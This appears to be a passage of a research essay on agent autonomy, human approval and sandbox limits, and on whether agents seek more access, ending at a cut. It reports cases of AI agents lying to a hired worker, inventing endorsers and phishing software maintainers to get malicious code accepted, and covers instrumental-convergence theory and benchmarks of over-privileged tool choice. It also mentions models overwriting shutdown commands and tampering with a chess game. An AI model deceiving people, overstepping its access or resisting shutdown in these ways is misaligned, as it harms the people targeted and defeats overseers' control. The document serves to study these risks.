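Whether automated approval improves on human approval depends on how carefully the person reviews. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But few of the testers were careful enough to outperform the classifier. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

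Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Switching from manual approval to auto mode can therefore raise an agent's autonomy while making it safer. It also makes the limit on autonomy depend on the skill of the model that reviews the agent's commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user intended. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that it offers no protection against an agent that strategically hides its intentions.

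### Fewer approvals in exchange for tighter access

Developers often restrict access so that they can safely ask for fewer approvals. Anthropic, for example, has written that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." Its earlier *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. Most commands inside the sandbox run without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of these prompts by 84%.

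This trade is sensible because someone who would have seen 100 prompts now sees 16, and so never gets past 50, after which the testers did worst. Users make a similar trade. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

The disadvantage is that a gap in the sandbox now matters more, because nobody is checking the actions that might go through it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The package server in OpenAI's July test runs was a gap of this kind.

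Setting autonomy low can also widen access, when too many approval requests lead users to loosen restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Others write a rule that allows any command starting with "python", which in effect lets the agent run any program it can write. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A company that sets autonomy low but lets its programmers change the settings may therefore end up with agents that have high autonomy and wide access.

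### Does capability pull the other settings upward?

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a reason to expect this pressure to grow. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, working out the best action and displaying it, with a person deciding whether to carry it out. Karnofsky thought such a "tool AI" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an AI that acts by itself. Gwern argues that people will prefer agents anyway.

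Part of the argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step of a process stays slow, speeding up the others helps less and less. Suppose an agent works on a task for 90 minutes and a person spends 10 minutes approving its actions. Removing the approval step cuts the total from 100 minutes to 90, or by 10%. If a new model does the same work in nine minutes, removing the approval step cuts the total from 19 minutes to nine, or by more than half. The company now gains much more speed by removing the step, even though approval takes no longer than before.

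Gwern adds that people become worse at checking the machine's choices. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, opponents increasingly won by exploiting the humans' mistakes. A person who can no longer judge the machine's choices may do more harm than good by overruling them.

The other part of the argument is that acting makes an AI more capable. A system that can choose which data to collect, run experiments and look things up will learn more than one limited to what people give it. A developer who wants a more capable system therefore has a reason to give it more access as well as more autonomy.

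Anthropic says its developers are more productive because it now routinely gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. It also argues that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become more capable. By its count, business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most productive programmers adopted it first.

The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns is harder to explain if greater capability directly raises autonomy. Anthropic concluded from this growth that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Greater capability seems to give people a reason to allow agents more autonomy, but they take time to respond and may decide not to.

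Some organisations and individuals do set limits on AI systems. Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. ExxonMobil gives its advisory system for oil-field engineers less autonomy than the system could manage. Gwern's argument is weaker there because saving a few minutes matters little compared with an irreversible equipment error. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they would never give an agent administrator rights, and 62% said they would never give it sensitive data.

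Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Anthropic's refusals look more like delays. The company expects to release models as capable as Mythos Preview more widely once defenders have strengthened important systems. In August it made auto mode the default on three kinds of plan, but left the mode optional for large companies to give their administrators time to review the change. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

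That change also raised the autonomy of agents whose users had never chosen a setting. Administrators can still set a different default or turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. A company that wants to keep its existing level of autonomy now has to choose it explicitly and prevent employees who find the prompts annoying from switching back to auto mode.

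## Can an agent get by persuasion what it was refused?

The approval prompts in a coding tool cover actions the agent could already take. An agent can also ask a person to do something it isn't permitted to do itself. An administrator can open a firewall, a colleague can forward a confidential file, and a software maintainer can accept a stranger's code. The agent's permissions may stay the same, but its authority includes whatever it can get these people to do.

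In Snyder's analysis, a program can't steal a right that it can get only if the holder grants it. An agent may still get such a right by persuading the holder. If a deployer denies an agent access to the customer database but lets it message the people who run the database, the limit depends on how well those people judge its requests.

An agent should sometimes be able to persuade a person to allow something it was refused. A coding agent that needs a package from a blocked server should ask for it and explain why, and the programmer should agree if the reason seems good. But a very persuasive agent might also get approval for bad requests, and approval would then be weak evidence that a request was reasonable.

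### The AI-box games

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with people who thought a highly intelligent AI would be safe on sealed hardware if it could only exchange text with its makers. He replied that it would talk someone into letting it out. Some of them said nothing could persuade them to do that, so he offered to play the part of the AI in a game.

The other player is the gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI. The two chat privately for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player can't offer real money, make real threats or win by a trick, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down after the first two games, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules in those games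 too.

Those games took place in March and July 2002, with $10 and then $20 at stake. Yudkowsky got out both times. The second game took about four hours, by his estimate.

The results are evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no. We can't tell from them how often persuasion works, because someone who wins only half of such games would still win the first two a quarter of the time. The gatekeepers were also guarding a fictional AI, so they had very little to lose by releasing it, and the persuader was human. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

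Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret. He told a mailing list that he didn't want readers to look through a transcript and decide they wouldn't have been convinced. His concern about hindsight is fair, but without the transcripts, readers can't judge whether the same arguments would work on a person guarding something real.

The rules leave out persuading someone other than the gatekeeper, which may be an easier way to escape. The gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI, and knows they are deciding whether to do so. Yudkowsky notes that if security were lax enough, a real AI could persuade "a night janitor with a cellphone". A company's agent is closer to the janitor case, because many employees hold some right the agent lacks and few of them think of themselves as gatekeepers.

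### The hired worker

In a test that became public in 2023, an AI agent misled a real person who was helping it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, was testing an early version of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it describes the test in *The TaskRabbit example*. The agent had hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the agent denied it and made up a personal reason for needing help, and the worker solved the puzzle.

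The researchers, not GPT-4, had the idea of recruiting a human. In the prompt, they told the agent that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. The agent had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand and described the results in text.

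The researcher also changed the agent's reasoning once. After the worker opened the account, the agent tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the problem to a second copy of itself, which wouldn't have helped. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. ARC Evals allowed such hints at the time to explore abilities slightly beyond what models could manage alone, but dropped the practice in later work.

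The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse, though nobody had suggested either. The attempt failed because the CAPTCHA expired before the agent could submit the last answer. The case is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a model of that generation would deceive a person to complete a task, but it is not evidence that the model would have looked for a person to deceive.

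### The maintainer who refused

By the summer of 2026, some agents were seeking out people on their own initiative. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. An agent had to work its way through a range and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet and that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. The table combines AISI's figures with a count of runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

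| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the ten runs weren't fully independent. The other models took no such actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that overstepped as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of showing nothing in nine runs.

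According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the long effort began when the agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an unrelated public software project, which it apparently took to be part of the test. The agent proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. Only the project's maintainers could accept it, so the agent tried to get their approval by inventing people who endorsed the change in public and by emailing the maintainers under false names.

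Another user of the site recognised the malware and warned everyone. The agent denied the accusation, altered the record of its earlier work and posted another endorsement from a reviewer it had invented. A maintainer refused the change.

The agent did get temporary access elsewhere, when someone who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert and not on a technical barrier.

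AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and none attacked the institute's own systems. But the internet connection also let them open accounts, send email and post on public websites. Anthropic's allowlist had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* points out that this agent's main strategy was social, whereas OpenAI's agents had relied on technical flaws. A stronger virtual machine would therefore have made no difference. Restricting the agent's connection to fetching tools from chosen servers probably would have helped, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

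AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It left that access unchanged as the agents using it became more capable, and admits that it didn't revisit its judgement quickly enough.

### How much to read into the incident

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given the open connection and the missing safeguards. AISI had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking, as it usually did, to measure the models' full capabilities. It agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, so the set-up didn't make these actions inevitable. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. AISI hadn't thought a ban necessary for models with alignment training.

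The institute adds that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested. This is true, but less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. OpenAI's agents had likewise gone furthest when their tasks seemed impossible. But the mistake can't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

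The hardest caveat to settle is whether the agent believed its targets were real, and AISI calls its own evidence mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up study, reports that the model called the people it was attacking "personas" and often stated that they were simulated. Its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The model also kept attacking in replays that gave it strong evidence that the maintainer was a real person.

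The Record describes another piece of evidence, which seems weaker. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and at one point the summary broke off with a statement declining to assist with social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal does suggest that the plan looked harmful to the smaller model, but Mythos 5 could have written the same plan while believing that everyone involved was fictional.

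The agent's beliefs matter a great deal for predicting how often this would happen outside a test, but much less for judging whether the limit would have held. If the maintainer had said yes, malicious code would have entered a real project whatever the agent believed.

The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable agent that is refused a right may try to get it by influencing the person who holds it. We can infer little about how often that succeeds, because the agent was a stranger with no reputation, asking for something that maintainers of public projects have learned to be wary of. An agent inside a company would start with an advantage, since its colleagues know it and grant its reasonable requests every day.

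### How persuasive are language models?

Controlled experiments have shown that models can be more persuasive than people, but they have not yet shown this for an agent seeking something it was refused. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those AISI tested, with human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Both tried to persuade people who were answering quiz and forecasting questions for money. Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for either true or false answers, and its success changed how much the quiz takers earned.

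The clearest effect sizes come from research on political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that began in August 2025. On immigration, language models shifted participants' answers by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 points for a video of a human advocate. The standard errors were 0.009 and 0.013, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, and a person who could answer objections might have done better.

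In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 model each tried to talk people into choosing a particular policy. In one experiment, which recruited 152 people, targets earned a bonus for choosing the policy that was best under the values assigned to them, so they had a reason to resist. The analysis kept 184 of 413 rounds, including 78 with o3. The researchers excluded 182 rounds because the target hadn't picked the best policy at the start, so the results describe people who had understood their own interests. If a model can be persuasive without planning around what the other person knows and wants, as the title indicates, then evidence that an agent is bad at reading people wouldn't show that it is bad at persuading them.

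It is unclear how much of this applies to requests for access. An average shift in opinion across many people doesn't predict whether a particular administrator will reverse a refusal. An administrator who gives a password to the wrong party may also lose their job, a risk that people don't face when they change their minds about immigration in a survey. But administrators may be easier to persuade in other respects, since few people have deep convictions about firewall rules and most of the requests administrators receive are reasonable. Persuasion may not even be necessary, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that nobody had argued for.

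An agent may also be able to choose whom to ask. Suppose ten administrators can each open a database, and each would wrongly agree to a bad request 5% of the time. A more persuasive model might raise that to 7.5%. If they decide independently and the agent asks all ten, the chance that it gets in is:

| Approvals needed | Each administrator errs 5% of the time | Each errs 7.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
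| Any one of the ten | 40% | 54% |
| Any two of the ten | 9% | 17% |

The error rates are invented, and real administrators might notice that colleagues had received the same request. Still, the calculation shows that the number of people who can grant a right affects an agent's chance of getting it after a refusal. In this example, requiring a second approval helps far more than making the model less persuasive would. Yudkowsky suggested testing something similar, a version of his game in which the AI has to convince a whole committee.

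The quiz experiment is closer to a request for access than the political one, because its participants lost money when a model misled them. They also complied less over repeated interactions, once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. The same wariness could protect a company where the same staff deal with the same agent for months.

It works only if people recognise the agent and find out how their earlier decisions turned out. In AISI's incident, the agent considered adopting a fresh identity after users had challenged its code, which would have wiped out its bad reputation. A company can prevent this by giving each agent one fixed account. It is harder to make sure people find out how their decisions turned out. An administrator who gives an agent too much access may never learn of the mistake because, as Lampson observed of leaks, there is often no sign that anything went wrong.

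### Asking for permissions

No published experiment appears to measure how often agents talk people into granting permissions they should have refused. Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant comes closest, but it varied only the approval rules. Every group read the same descriptions of the assistant's actions, so the experiment can't show what difference a more persuasive request would make.

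An experiment on persuasion would have to vary how the agent's request is presented. Some participants could read a fixed, neutral description of the request, while others read the agent's own argument for it and could question the agent. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger models. Without such results, nobody can quantify how much a more capable model weakens a limit that depends on someone's approval.

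Research on ordinary permission decisions suggests where persuasion might work. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners consider a request's scope and risk, whether they can undo the action, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. They understand agents mainly through what they can see. If the agent writes its own requests, much of what they see about scope and risk comes from the party that wants the permission. A tool that works out the scope from the action itself gives the agent less opportunity to persuade them.

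People also judge an agent by its record. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made mistakes. This reaction is sensible, but it suggests that a more capable agent, which makes fewer visible mistakes, will receive more access without having to argue for it. Doing a task well is not evidence that an agent will stay within its limits. Mythos 5, for example, was among the most capable models available when it attacked the software project.

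The same study proposes replacing many of these decisions with a program that predicts what each user would allow. The program was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but only 66.9% for users whose earlier choices it hadn't seen. It would spare people from repeated requests, and an agent couldn't gain approval just by asking again. But it relies partly on a language model, which may be open to prompt injection, and it learns from people's past choices. The study found that users tend to grant agents more than the agents need, so the program could learn to do the same.

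## Is there a general reason for agents to seek access?

Nobody had told the Mythos 5 agent to get its code into a stranger's software project, but it apparently thought this would help it finish a test. Access was an instrumental goal, which is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Since 2008, several researchers have argued that almost any agent with almost any goal has a reason to want more access. If they are right, anyone who restricts a capable agent's access should expect the agent to test the restriction.

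### The argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He included drives to avoid harm and to acquire resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't feel an urge to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

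Even a very limited goal can give an agent a reason to seek more resources or access. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Similarly, a coding agent that has fixed a failing test could become a little more certain that the fix works by reading the logs on another server.

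Bostrom was writing about superintelligent agents and resources on the scale of galaxies. A version about access can be more modest:

1. The agent has a goal and can plan how to achieve it.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, more access would raise the agent's chance of success.
3. A capable enough agent will notice this.
4. Getting the access often costs the agent less, measured by its own goal, than the access is worth.
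5. The agent has no other goal or trained rule that outweighs the gain.
6. Therefore many capable agents, with many different goals, will try to get more access than they have.

Bostrom argues from something like premise 2 to something like the conclusion. He does accept that an agent may not find new resources worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to get them easily or if rivals already hold them. Most of the later dispute is about premises 4 and 5.

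### A proof about keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. They modelled an agent that can take resources from parts of the world it doesn't care about and use them in the parts it does. The agent has a reason to take resources whenever extracting them yields more than it uses up.

The best-known results, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), concern an agent's options. For example, suppose an agent can work offline, which leads to outcome A, or connect to a network and then choose between outcomes B and C. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and two of the three require the network, so connecting is the better choice two times in three. If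 the network offered nine outcomes instead of two, connecting would be better nine times in ten.

Turner and colleagues work with a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function *R* gives each state a number. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with each step into the future counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

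POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could get starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

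If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the offline state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The networked state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. (The two-in-three chance that connecting is better doesn't depend on this even spread.)

Their theorem doesn't need the even spread either. Take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, there are six arrangements. Outcome A gets the 3 in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four, so connecting wins by four to two. The general result compares two actions under two conditions:

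- Swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every future available after the second action into one available after the first. The first action therefore offers a copy of everything the second offers.
- The agent can't reach the states that follow either action without taking one of the two.

Under these conditions, the first action is optimal in at least as many shuffles as the second, for every γ and every starting distribution of rewards. If the first action also offers an extra future that is uniquely best under some rewards, it is sometimes optimal in strictly more shuffles.

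A companion theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Under most shuffles, such an agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The theorems don't show that agents will always go for the most powerful state they can reach. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first is optimal only a third of the time, because gaining power can be a detour. A coding agent that could become an administrator in an hour may still do better by fixing the bug in five minutes.

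### Wanting access and going after it

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

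The small case shows how much the drawbacks of connecting to the network matter. Suppose the values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that delay or the risk of failure lowers the value of connecting by *c* on the same scale. The chance that connecting is still the better choice is then 2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3.

| Cost of connecting | Chance that connecting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
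| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 21% |

A cost of about a sixth of the whole range is enough to remove the bias.

Gallow also tests the thesis with decision theory, imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the result above, because offline outcome A beats B half the time and C half the time, but beats both only a third of the time. Gallow agrees that an agent facing a series of decisions will tend to favour acts that allow more choices later. He finds that it will also tend to leave less to chance and, in many cases, to preserve its desires, but he finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival.

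One of his examples shows that an agent may seek more choices even at the risk of its survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, although this may kill it. An agent that tries to break out of a monitored sandbox is in a similar position, because it may gain many new options, or its operator may notice and shut it down.

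This objection seems right, but it narrows the prediction about access more than it refutes it. A monitored boundary can make premise 4 false if the agent expects to be caught and being caught would interfere with its goal. Premise 4 is much more plausible when access takes almost no effort, as when a deployer has connected a powerful tool that the task doesn't need or somebody has left a working password on a public page. In those cases the agent keeps its old options and adds new ones at little risk.

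### Are trained agents anything like random ones?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This distinction challenges premise 5, since an agent may see that a colleague's password would be useful and still leave it alone.

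Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The conclusion about access doesn't depend on agents seeking power on a catastrophic scale, so his objection about scale doesn't undermine it, but his other two objections apply directly.

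One objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. We could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. By the same reasoning, a company could draw an agent away from a live database by offering it a thousand identical test copies instead. If this seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would treat the added states as much the same. But then we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states.

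A defender of the theorems can reply that network access opens up outcomes that really differ. This is probably true, but the argument then depends on what the access is good for rather than on how many states it leads to.

The other objection is that training doesn't select among the shuffles at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most shuffles of those values favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a criminal, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing. Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They say that developers usually try to specify a good reward, that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal.

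Later theorems relax these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) cover non-optimal agents that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can point them at different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) cover trained agents, assuming that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to these extensions too.

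A simpler reply, which doesn't rely on random goals, is that developers train agents to finish tasks, and data and tools help with most tasks. If the coding agent needs a package that is available only online, connecting is always better, not just two times in three. But connecting is never better if the agent can finish offline and training has taught it to stay offline when told. The goals and rules that training produces therefore matter far more than a count of possible goals.

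Thorstad thinks language models understand human values well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused, for the right reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about behaviour, since an agent can know that an action is wrong and still take it. For example, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

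### Three explanations of access-seeking

An agent may seek access it doesn't have for at least three reasons. It may have a lasting drive for power and want the access for use beyond its present task. It may want the access only to finish that task. Or it may be acting from habit, repeating the kinds of actions that training rewarded whether or not they help. Only the first explanation requires long-term goals. The argument above supports the second at least as well as the first, because an agent that will stop running in ten minutes may still need a password to finish its task.

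The explanations predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Lasting drive for power | Means to the task | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's existing tools work well | Takes wider access if this seems safe | Has little reason to take more | Takes more if the situation resembles training |
| The wider access can't help with the task | Still wants it | Ignores it | May take it anyway |
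| The task is finished | Tries to keep the access | Has no reason to keep it | Depends on what training rewarded |
| Developers change the training rewards but not the situation | May hide the drive | Changes only if its goal or its view of the costs changes | Changes its behaviour |

A deployer needs to know which explanation is correct because the remedies differ. Better tools would remove most of the second problem but do little about the first. Retraining should work well against a habit, but an agent with a lasting drive might learn to behave only while someone is watching.

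Many published tests of power-seeking can't distinguish between the explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two behaviours that researchers often use as stand-ins for it. In one, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially when the researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models working through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. Both behaviours would be useful to an agent that wanted power, but also to one that only wanted to win the game or finish the problems.

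The attack on Hugging Face is similarly ambiguous. Most of the agents were trying to find out how their test was scored, so the access was a means to the task. But training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exceeding their limits.

### Do agents choose more privilege than they need?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that comes closer to separating the explanations. Each of its 544 simulated tasks offers six tools, any of which can do the whole job. Three are narrow, and the other three have higher privileges, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip a safety check. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel tools, which notify people and keep a log, or write directly to the database, which skips the notifications and the log.

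The first time an agent calls a narrow tool, it gets a temporary error unrelated to permissions. A second call to the same tool works. The high-privilege tools always work the first time. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three narrow ones.

Six of the 11 models tested made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 made such choices in about 10% of tasks. It chose a high-privilege tool first in five tasks, after one narrow tool in 13, and after two narrow tools in 35.

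Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models in October. They also counted high-privilege calls made after the agent had tried every narrow tool once. These calls were still unnecessary because any narrow tool would have worked on a second try. The last column shows the results when they labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the agent to prefer the lowest level that would do.

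| Model | High-privilege tool chosen first | Chosen before trying all narrow tools | Chosen at any point | Chosen at any point, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
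| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The first column is the most informative about motive. An agent with a strong drive for power should often choose the powerful tool straight away, since the simulation has no penalty for doing so, but hardly any did. Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models with the errors switched off. Under that condition, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a high-privilege tool in only 6.1% of tasks and Qwen3-8B in 8.1%, so most of these two models' over-privileged choices were a reaction to failure.

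The kind of privilege the models chose also suggests that they weren't seeking influence. In Yang and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-397B made over-privileged choices in 45.7% of the tasks where the powerful tools skipped a safety check, but in only 13.1% of those where the tools affected more people or systems than necessary. An agent seeking influence might be expected to do the reverse. However, the two groups contain different tasks, which limits the comparison, and some models showed little difference between them.

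A single instruction also made a large difference. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With no guidance, it tried one narrow tool, got the error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels alone, it tried all three narrow tools before switching. With the labels and the instruction, which advised retrying at the same privilege level, it called the first tool again and succeeded. Across all the tasks, the model completed 51.1% without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

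These results are more consistent with agents seeking access as a means to finish the task than with a lasting drive for access, but they don't rule out habit. Training may have taught models to switch to a stronger tool after an error, which would produce similar numbers. Convenience could also play a part. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess privilege, gives some of its broader tools fewer details to fill in, so an agent might choose one just because it is easier to use.

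Yang and colleagues' experiments show that training can change the tendency, but not why it exists. Two models trained to refuse harmful requests became far less willing to help with them, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at choosing lower privileges cut the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. That training could have replaced a habit or taught the model to treat higher privilege as a drawback.

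A better test would offer an agent access that plainly can't help with its task, or check whether it keeps a credential after it has finished. Neither study did this. To test for habit, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is rewarded for switching to stronger tools, then give both tasks where switching is useless.

The rates also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of tasks in the first study but 12.9% in the second. Without extra guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates in the table, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is good behaviour for an agent that might do damage, but a user who wanted the job done would have to tell it to try again.

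### Pressure on the limits

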